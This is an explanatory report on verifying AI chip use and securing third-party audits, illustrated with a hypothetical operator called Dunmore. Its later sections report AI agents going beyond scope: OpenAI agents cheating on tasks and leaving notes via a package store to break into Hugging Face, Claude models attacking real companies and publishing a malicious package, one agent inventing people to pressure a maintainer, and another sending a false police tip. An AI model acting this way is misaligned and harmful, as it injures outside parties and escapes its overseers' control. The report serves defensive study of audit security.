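| Checking serial numbers on site | The listed chips are in the hall | In use for US export controls |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | The chip is roughly where Dunmore says | Prototype on H100 chips; NVIDIA is developing its own version |
| Measuring a chip's electric current | The chip is doing only the declared work | Experiment on one chip |
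| Monitoring the hall's outside connections | No undeclared data is leaving | Design |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently train a large model together | Proposal |
| Taking sample chips apart | Nobody has altered the hardware | Proposal |
| Short-notice visits under an AI agreement | Dunmore did not prepare the site for inspectors | Proposal |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors can count chips. The company first supplies an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the inventory.

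If 100 of Dunmore's 2,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one chip were missing, the chance would be 3%. A sample from the list can't reveal chips that Dunmore left off it, so the inspectors also have to walk through the hall and look for racks that are not on the map.

Inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced the servers they had shipped with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, test that machines work,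 and examine labels for signs of tampering. Inspectors can also verify a running chip's identity using the secret key inside it, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

Inspectors can do some of this work remotely. In a video walkthrough, Dunmore's staff would carry the camera while the auditor told them which rack to open or gave them a code to hold up. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video.

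Timing a chip's replies gives evidence of its location. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a server within one millisecond of the request, the chip is probably no more than 100 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because anyone can delay a message. Avellar and Grunewald would use cheap remote checks first and save visits for high-risk cases or suspicious results.

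### Checking what the chips are doing

Even an accurate count does not show what the chips are doing. Cabling provides some evidence, because chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer customers' questions but would be of little use for training a large model together. An inspector could check the cables during a visit.

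Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether electric current can reveal secret training. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on current from permitted work, which was idling and running a finished model, and it raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between permitted work and secret training. Half of the alarms came within three seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

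An operator could defeat the detector by interfering with the recordings it learns from. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one disguised training run completely, and nothing in its behaviour during permitted work suggested a fault. During the first recordings, an inspector would therefore need to be beside the machine or have some other way of knowing what it was running. The experiment used a very small model, and Kimpson did not test disguises adjusted to evade the detector.

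*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every network connection between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector would receive only hashes, short fingerprints that can later confirm whether particular data crossed the connection without revealing the data. The device could detect the results of secret work leaving the data centre, but not the work itself. It would also miss a hidden radio transmitter, so someone would still have to search the building.

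All these checks are less reliable if someone has altered the hardware, which is why AAL-4 includes taking sample chips apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. It also says that many of the technologies for checking AI agreements do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

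Collecting the sample would be easier. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials could name particular chips and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Dunmore would already replace about nine of its 2,000 chips a year, so giving up a few more would be a small burden.

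### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously check how declared sites use their chips. It mentions American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without government inspectors on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

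The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material, and the agency verifies these declarations with visits, cameras in tamper-evident housings, environmental samples and satellite images. For years it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald say this reliance contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

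The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear abilities. It also gained wider powers under the Additional Protocol, which many states have since accepted. The protocol lets inspectors visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site for another inspection.

An audit of Dunmore could fail in the same way, because even a perfect count in the rented hall would not show whether there is a second hall elsewhere. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden hall the size of Dunmore's would need only about 2 megawatts, so satellites might miss it. Auditors would be more likely to find it through purchase records, electricity bills and interviews with staff.

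The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed rules on secrecy. Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their manufacturing methods. For challenge inspections, the Convention therefore allows **managed access**. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a particular room. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some of the buildings to inspect instead of entering all of them. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

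Suppose an auditor finds a locked cage that is missing from Dunmore's map, and Dunmore says it holds a secret prototype. Dunmore could cover the machines and let the auditor examine the cage's power supply. A hundred H100 chips at full load use about 70 kilowatts, so a cage whose supply can deliver only five kilowatts can't be running them, though it could still be storing them. If the auditors need to know how many chips Dunmore owns, one of them might have to go in without a camera and report only the number.

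Countries have rehearsed challenge inspections, but no member demanded a real one in the Convention's first 25 years, so the procedure is less proven than its age suggests. It also binds states, not private companies like Dunmore. An auditor would need a contract that requires the company to answer and states what the auditor will conclude if it doesn't.

### Operators' objections

Tlaie and Farrell consider mandatory on-site evaluation by foreigners unworkable for now, because governments may see it as an intrusion on their sovereignty and a cover for espionage. Similar Soviet objections delayed arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

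The same paper suggests trial inspections of only the largest AI clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks and check the remote monitoring equipment for tampering. They would be unlikely to find a problem they were not looking for, so this kind of visit works only if the remote monitoring is good.

**Safety.** A data hall contains high-voltage equipment, and a visitor who pulls out the wrong cable could stop a training run. The operator's technicians can handle the machines while the inspectors choose which ones to open and watch the work. Inspectors will also need a safety briefing, which gives the operator time to hide things. One inspector could take the briefing in advance and watch the exits while the others take theirs.

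In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including ones for the nuclear and chemical industries. They sketch a law under which the government would inspect developers of high-risk AI in person and run its own penetration tests. Of the four approaches they compare, they expect this one to provide the most security and burden industry the most. They recommend matching the requirements to each company's level of risk.

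**Tenants' rights.** Other customers in a shared hall may have contracts that forbid strangers near their machines, and neither Dunmore nor the data centre's operator can waive those rights for them. Researchers have given this problem less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, assess only the technical feasibility of inspection, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

The operator could cover the neighbouring racks, choose a route that avoids them and forbid photographs. It could also add an inspection clause to new leases, though existing tenants might refuse one. The auditor's report should then identify the parts of the hall that nobody inspected, because Dunmore could have rented racks there under another company's name.

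## Leaks and theft through access given to auditors

Clean rooms and secure enclaves keep a developer's secrets in one controlled place, but many auditors still work from their own offices with logins, keys and files that developers have sent them. A thief who breaks into an auditor's network can use or copy whatever the auditor could, and a member of the auditor's staff can do the same without breaking in. If nobody closes the auditor's account when the audit ends, anyone who later gets the password can use it.

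Auditors are also attractive targets because one firm may test models for several developers, and its security may be weaker than theirs. A thief who broke into a firm that audits four developers might reach unreleased models from all of them.

### Eight things that could go wrong

The most detailed expert assessment of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 experts who contributed included evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how much access auditors get, supported the project, though the researchers say that their views are not necessarily Google's.

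The paper covers only closed models, whose weights the public can't download, and only private auditors, not regulators. It lists seven categories of risk and adds weaponisation, which may result from the others. The eight might look like this at Dunmore.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns enough about Dunmore's training methods to build a similar model |
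| Model manipulation | Someone uses an auditor's fine-tuning access to plant a backdoor |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards with a clever prompt, or hides instructions in a document the model reads |
| Accidental exposure | An auditor saves confidential test results in a folder that anyone can open |
| Credential compromise | A thief tricks a tester into revealing a login |
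| Access persistence | The auditor's account still works months after the audit |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to carry out a cyberattack |

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical and that their real examples don't necessarily involve auditors. Some of the examples also fit their categories loosely. For access persistence, they cite a Business Insider report about an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. The folder held guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. It was exposed because someone had set it up badly, not because anyone had kept access after a contract ended.

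### Rating each kind of access

The taskforce's main product is a matrix that rates how far each kind of access would help an attacker. It has eight rows for kinds of access and eight columns for risks. The taskforce rated 47 of the 64 cells and marked the other 17 as not applicable. The paper mentions six kinds of access in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows partly because it lists training data and evaluation results separately.

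A high rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps significantly but is not the main route, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. Three rows are especially useful for planning an audit.

| Risk | Querying the model | Changing its internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
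| Model theft | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | High |

Querying is one of the least risky kinds of access. It is rated high for jailbreaks mostly because jailbreaking a model requires sending it a prompt. Dunmore's customers can try that too, so an auditor's access adds danger mainly when it includes an unreleased version or one without safeguards. Querying is rated medium for theft because of distillation, which means training an imitation on many of the model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through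 OpenAI's API. A thief could do it faster with an auditor's key, because auditors often get generous rate limits.

Changing a model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other row in the matrix. The row covers fine-tuning, altering activations and modifying safety controls. A change to the weights persists and affects everyone who later uses that model, whereas the effect of a jailbreak ends with the conversation. The matrix doesn't distinguish between changing the live model and changing a copy, but the risks are very different. If the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy and Dunmore then deletes it, a backdoor planted there will never reach a customer. A thief might still steal the copy before then, and it would be valuable if the auditor had trained away its safeguards.

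Computing infrastructure means the servers that run the model and the details of their hardware, network, power and cooling. Hurel and colleagues call access to it the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They don't explain why, but an intruder with an administrator's powers can edit the logs, and can create new accounts or install hidden software that may keep working after the original login is cancelled.

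The matrix has no row for vulnerability scans or site visits, but an auditor with administrator logins for a credentialed scan of Dunmore's staging servers has something close to infrastructure access. Network auditors should therefore pay most attention to the infrastructure access row, even if they never prompt the model.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expect them to vary with context. The ratings also don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so counting the high ratings is the wrong way to rank kinds of access. Most developers would much rather have a tester jailbreak their model, which has a high rating under querying, than lose their weights, which has a medium one.

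### Controls and who is responsible for them

The taskforce matched the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. The most important ones for Dunmore and its auditor would work roughly as follows.

| Control | How it would work | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Each login stops working on the last day of the audit unless Dunmore renews it | Developer |
| Hardware security keys | A tester needs a small physical device to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough | Developer |
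| No-export environment | The auditor can study the weights on Dunmore's machines but can't copy them out | Developer |
| Session logs | Dunmore and the auditor record what each account does, and somebody reads the record | Both |
| Vetting | The two sides screen the testers and assess the auditor's own security before access begins | Both |
| Notice of breach | Whoever discovers a break-in has to tell the other side | Both |

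Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control. They make the developer and auditor jointly responsible for every contractual control and almost every procedure, and assign nothing to the auditor alone. Giving the developer the technical controls makes sense where Dunmore issues the logins and can limit what they give access to. But Dunmore can't see whether a tester has pasted a key into a program on a home computer, and only the auditor can prevent that.

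The list gives no controls for model manipulation, even though that is one of the four risks rated high for changing a model's internals. Some measures against jailbreaks would help, such as confining fine-tuning to an isolated system. Dunmore could also compute a short fingerprint of the live weights before the audit and check afterwards that it hasn't changed.

The contract should set a deadline for reporting a breach. The taskforce suggests a fixed number of hours for reporting a dangerous ability found in a model, but gives no period for reporting a stolen login. A limit in hours would be sensible there too, because Dunmore can cancel a key within minutes of learning that it was stolen. The duty should also apply to Dunmore, because intruders who get into its network may find the auditor's private test questions.

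Vetting auditors offers little guarantee against security failures. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup trusted by top AI labs, but a misconfiguration there gave models being tested a way to reach the internet.

### Meta's weights and Drift's tokens

Two of the taskforce's examples, one from AI research and one from ordinary business software, show how access given to outsiders can spread.

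In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its new language model. The complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues say the researchers had received it for safety and security work, but Meta had offered it for research in general. The case is therefore only an analogy for a leak by an auditor, but a close one, since an auditor with a copy of Dunmore's weights could leak them in the same way.

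The taskforce classes the leak as accidental exposure. Meta did not mean to publish the weights, but whoever uploaded them presumably did so on purpose, so the leak looks more like theft. The matrix rates both risks high for anyone who can read a model's weights, so its rating fits this case under either label. Expiring logins would not have helped, because the researchers already had the files and Meta couldn't recall them. A no-export environment would probably have prevented the leak.

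The second example involves Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies connected Drift to their other systems, including the customer records they kept with Salesforce. To make these connections, Drift stored OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a new login.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders were in the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded material and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to take data from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

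In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) initially described a campaign to steal Salesforce data. Two days later they warned that it had also reached other connected systems, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

No auditor was involved in the Drift thefts, so this is an analogy too. Like a busy audit firm, Drift held working access to many clients at once, and one break-in exposed them all. Hardware keys on the customers' own logins would not have stopped the thieves, because someone who holds a token doesn't have to log in. Giving each token access to as little data as possible and replacing it often would have helped more.

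### A contractor's login and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person, whose account was supported by screenshots and a live demonstration.

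One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of them. The group still had to find Mythos, and guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, according to Bloomberg's report, as quoted on Slashdot. The group had learned about that format from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

Mercor recruits experts to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) traces the company's data breach to malware inserted into LiteLLM, a widely used software tool. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at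 risk* (2026). Mercor was a data supplier rather than an auditor, but the forum group apparently used information from its breach to work out where to try a login that came from a different contractor.

Anthropic said in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In that statement, Anthropic did not confirm the rest of the report, including the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

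If the story is right, the contractor had an auditor's access in the broad sense, since the job was to evaluate models. The press accounts don't describe the evaluations, which may have been routine work such as rating answers. They also don't make clear whether the contract was still running. If it had ended, the contractor's access also outlasted the contract.

A hardware key would not have helped, because nobody needed to steal a password. The obvious remedy is to restrict each login to the models assigned to its holder, and to assume that outsiders will guess the addresses of the others. The group reportedly built simple websites and avoided prompts about hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, so a reviewer searching the session logs for dangerous requests would have missed them. The reviewer would have had a much better chance of catching them by checking whether each account had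 used only the models it was allowed to use.

### METR's stolen key

The clearest case of theft from an auditor happened at METR and began with an employee's side project. METR investigated the theft with a security consultancy and published an unusually frank account (METR, 2026), after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had written the application with AI and put it behind a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI.

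Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were also used to strange error messages, many of which meant nothing, and to enormous workloads, so heavy use that would look suspicious at an ordinary company looked to them like another evaluation.

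The damage went no further because the key gave access only to models that were already public. METR keeps unreleased models, hidden reasoning and developers' trade secrets behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to any of that material.

The theft of METR's key through an agent that held it exposes a weakness in the RUSI matrix. The matrix marks credential compromise as not applicable to the tools and connections around a model, although the taskforce's description of that row includes API credentials and authentication tokens. An earlier table in the same paper lists credential compromise as a risk for this kind of access.

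The case also shows the limits of expiring credentials. A key that lasted a week would have cut the theft short only if METR had put the replacement somewhere else, because the attacker had added another way to log in to the server and could have taken the new key from there. A daily spending limit would have worked better. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, tightened its rules on putting its keys on personal machines, and introduced a security review for applications that researchers make public.

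In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it worked out what was happening.

During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through a website that displays records of its tests. The database was supposed to hold results only from public models, but it also contained some output from more sensitive models. METR took the vulnerable service offline during its first response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found and reported it. The attackers had made a passing attempt on the service, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

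METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common outside check of a company's security controls. A developer that vetted METR before granting access would probably have been satisfied, but would not have found a personal server that a researcher set up later. Developers need to check on auditors during an audit as well as before it.

### Security as a reason to refuse access

Dunmore could quote the RUSI matrix in a letter refusing almost any request, since every row contains at least one rating of medium or high. Hurel and colleagues oppose this use of their work, arguing against blanket restrictions and warning that security fears may be stifling outside evaluation. They also cite the UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, which reported that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies worry about security and commercial secrets.

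Participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 wanted both deeper access and better protection, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. Some developers might reply that they will grant deeper access once secure arrangements exist. Tlaie and Farrell answer a similar objection by arguing that delay lets weak or opaque practices become industry norms. They would start with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, and match the safeguards to the skill of the likely attackers. An auditor who handles unreleased weights may need protection against a foreign intelligence service, but one who sends ordinary queries to a public model does not.

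There is little evidence of actual harm from auditors. METR lost credits, and an evaluation contractor's worker reportedly gave a small group access to Mythos. None of the taskforce's examples is a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights through an auditor. This is only mildly reassuring, because few auditors have had access to such weights and companies don't disclose every incident.

AI developers also lose secrets in ways that don't involve auditors. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. The public first learned of Anthropic's model Mythos because a security lapse had left details of it in an open database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez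 that thousands of people at the companies testing Mythos probably had access to it. Giving access to three more people from an audit firm would have added little to the risk of a leak.

A fair way to test a refusal by Dunmore is to compare it with the access Dunmore gives its own staff. If 200 employees can open the training records from their laptops, Dunmore can't plausibly claim that letting one vetted auditor read them in a supervised room is too dangerous. If only four employees can touch the weights, and only from a locked room, its reluctance to send a copy to an auditor's office is reasonable. Dunmore should then say which controls would make the work acceptable, such as having the auditor use the same room. The auditor can then meet those conditions or, if Dunmore names none, report that.

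## Tests that disrupted systems or went beyond their scope

A test can break the system being examined or spread to someone else's, even if the auditor keeps every login safe. Operators of factories and pipelines learned this from ordinary network tests. In 2026, several AI developers and a government tester ran into the same problem when AI models under test attacked real outside systems.

### Scans that stopped machines

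NIST's *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (2015) describes three accidents, none at an AI developer. Two began with a ping sweep, one of the least intrusive kinds of scan, which sends a short message to every address in a range to see which machines respond. On one network, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung 180 degrees during a sweep. At a chip factory, a sweep intended to list the machines on the network froze a production control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

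In the third accident, a natural gas utility hired consultants for a penetration test of its office network. The consultants went beyond that scope, into a part of the network that connected directly to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Industrial controllers are small computers that open valves, run pumps and switch power. Many have little memory, stay in service for decades and run network software that their makers tested only with expected messages. An unexpected message can fill the memory or stall the processor. If the same processor runs the equipment, the equipment stalls too. Many controllers also carry out any well-formed command without requiring a login.

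Data centres use similar devices to run their chillers, pumps, backup batteries and generators. Dunmore's hall draws roughly 2 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If the hall covers 1,000 square metres and has a four-metre ceiling, it holds about 4,800 kilograms of air. Without cooling, the heat would warm that air by ten degrees in 24 seconds. The racks and walls would absorb some of the heat, and the machines would slow down or switch themselves off, but a technician would probably still have only minutes to work out that a scan had frozen a pump controller.

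Before scanning anything in the hall, an auditor should therefore ask whether the cooling and power controls share a network with the computers. If they do, the auditor can list the controllers without probing them by reading the network switches' records or following the cables. Riskier tests can be tried on a spare unit. NIST's examples are at least a decade old and newer controllers may be sturdier, but building equipment often stays in use through several generations of computers.

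### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Several warnings preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the break-in, and OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report in August.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package store that could make outside connections.

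- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in the store, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a stepping stone. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
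- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the store offline. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
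- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI back to ExploitGym. It made the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the first break-in at Hugging Face, and it had received the June alert two weeks before that break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board when they rebuilt the store. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

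The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tasks, and they guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Along the way, the agents used a stranger's account at another company and broke into a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

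### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several leading developers.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

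In the most damaging incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the fifteen leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The third model, a research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

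Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company discovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

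Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the tester's side. Irregular's staff normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real organisation, but in this case they missed a little-known website. Irregular says the model's instructions included the target's internal addresses, and that nobody told it to go anywhere else. Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search. Both accounts can be true, because giving the target's addresses doesn't forbid testing other systems. A human penetration tester would probably have understood the limit anyway. Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it.

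Irregular also attributes the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. All four incidents involved the open connection, but the duplicate name explains only the Opus 4.7 incident.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem, which suggests that an audit firm serving many developers can repeat one mistake across all of them. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests. *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that three companies were involved.

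### A British test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools a real attacker would use. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

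In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that, in several cases, only human vigilance had prevented harm.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour began. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day.

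No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox into the Institute's other systems, but agents did go beyond the scope of the test. AISI had not told them what they must not do online, because it thought models with safety training did not need such instructions. An error in some prompts also led agents to conclude that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond it.

### A form that the instructions did not mention

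Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. In these cases, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and web access.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, and came across a page about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not ban filling in forms, so the model used a Philadelphia police form to send an invented tip about someone seen near the scene.

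The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the break-ins. The tip shows the weakness of a scope that lists only what is forbidden, because its author has to anticipate every action that should be forbidden. A scope that allowed reading pages but not submitting anything would have been shorter and safer.

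The table compares the tests for which the developer or tester has published details.

| Test | Intended limits | Actual connection | What agents reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Sandbox with a package store | Internet, through flaws in the store | Hugging Face; customers of two other companies | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link nine days after the first break-in |
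| Claude Opus 4.7 | Simulation without internet | Internet, by mistake | A real company's database | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulation without internet | Internet, by mistake | 15 systems that installed its package; a security company's database | PyPI removed the package in about an hour; Anthropic found the cause in July |
| Anthropic's research model | Simulation without internet | Internet, by mistake | One company's application | Anthropic, in its July review |
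| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulation without internet | Internet, by mistake | Outside companies' systems | Anthropic, seven months later |
| AISI's challenge | Solve the challenge; use the internet for tools | Internet, on purpose | GitHub and people who use it | AISI, about three days after it began |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No logins, purchases or destructive submissions | Internet, on purpose | A police tip form | Anthropic; the police complained of a two-month delay |

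None of the break-ins was discovered by a monitor built to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI and AISI found theirs with general security tools, and Anthropic checked for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own case. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Irregular explains that monitoring is difficult because the model is supposed to hack during these tests, so an ordinary detector flags most of its permitted actions. A run that goes out of scope may also do so only after hundreds of steps.

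### Whose permission, and who answers for the intrusion

The companies whose systems the models entered had not consented. Irregular could authorise an attack on its fictional company but not on the real company with the same name, and a model's conclusion that a target is simulated cannot replace the owner's consent.

The mistake may still affect who is to blame, because computer crime laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and Anthropic's and Irregular's staff believed that the tests had no internet access. The model is not a legal person, and it is unclear whether a court would treat its reasoning as evidence of anyone's intention. A company seeking compensation might do better to argue that the testers were careless.

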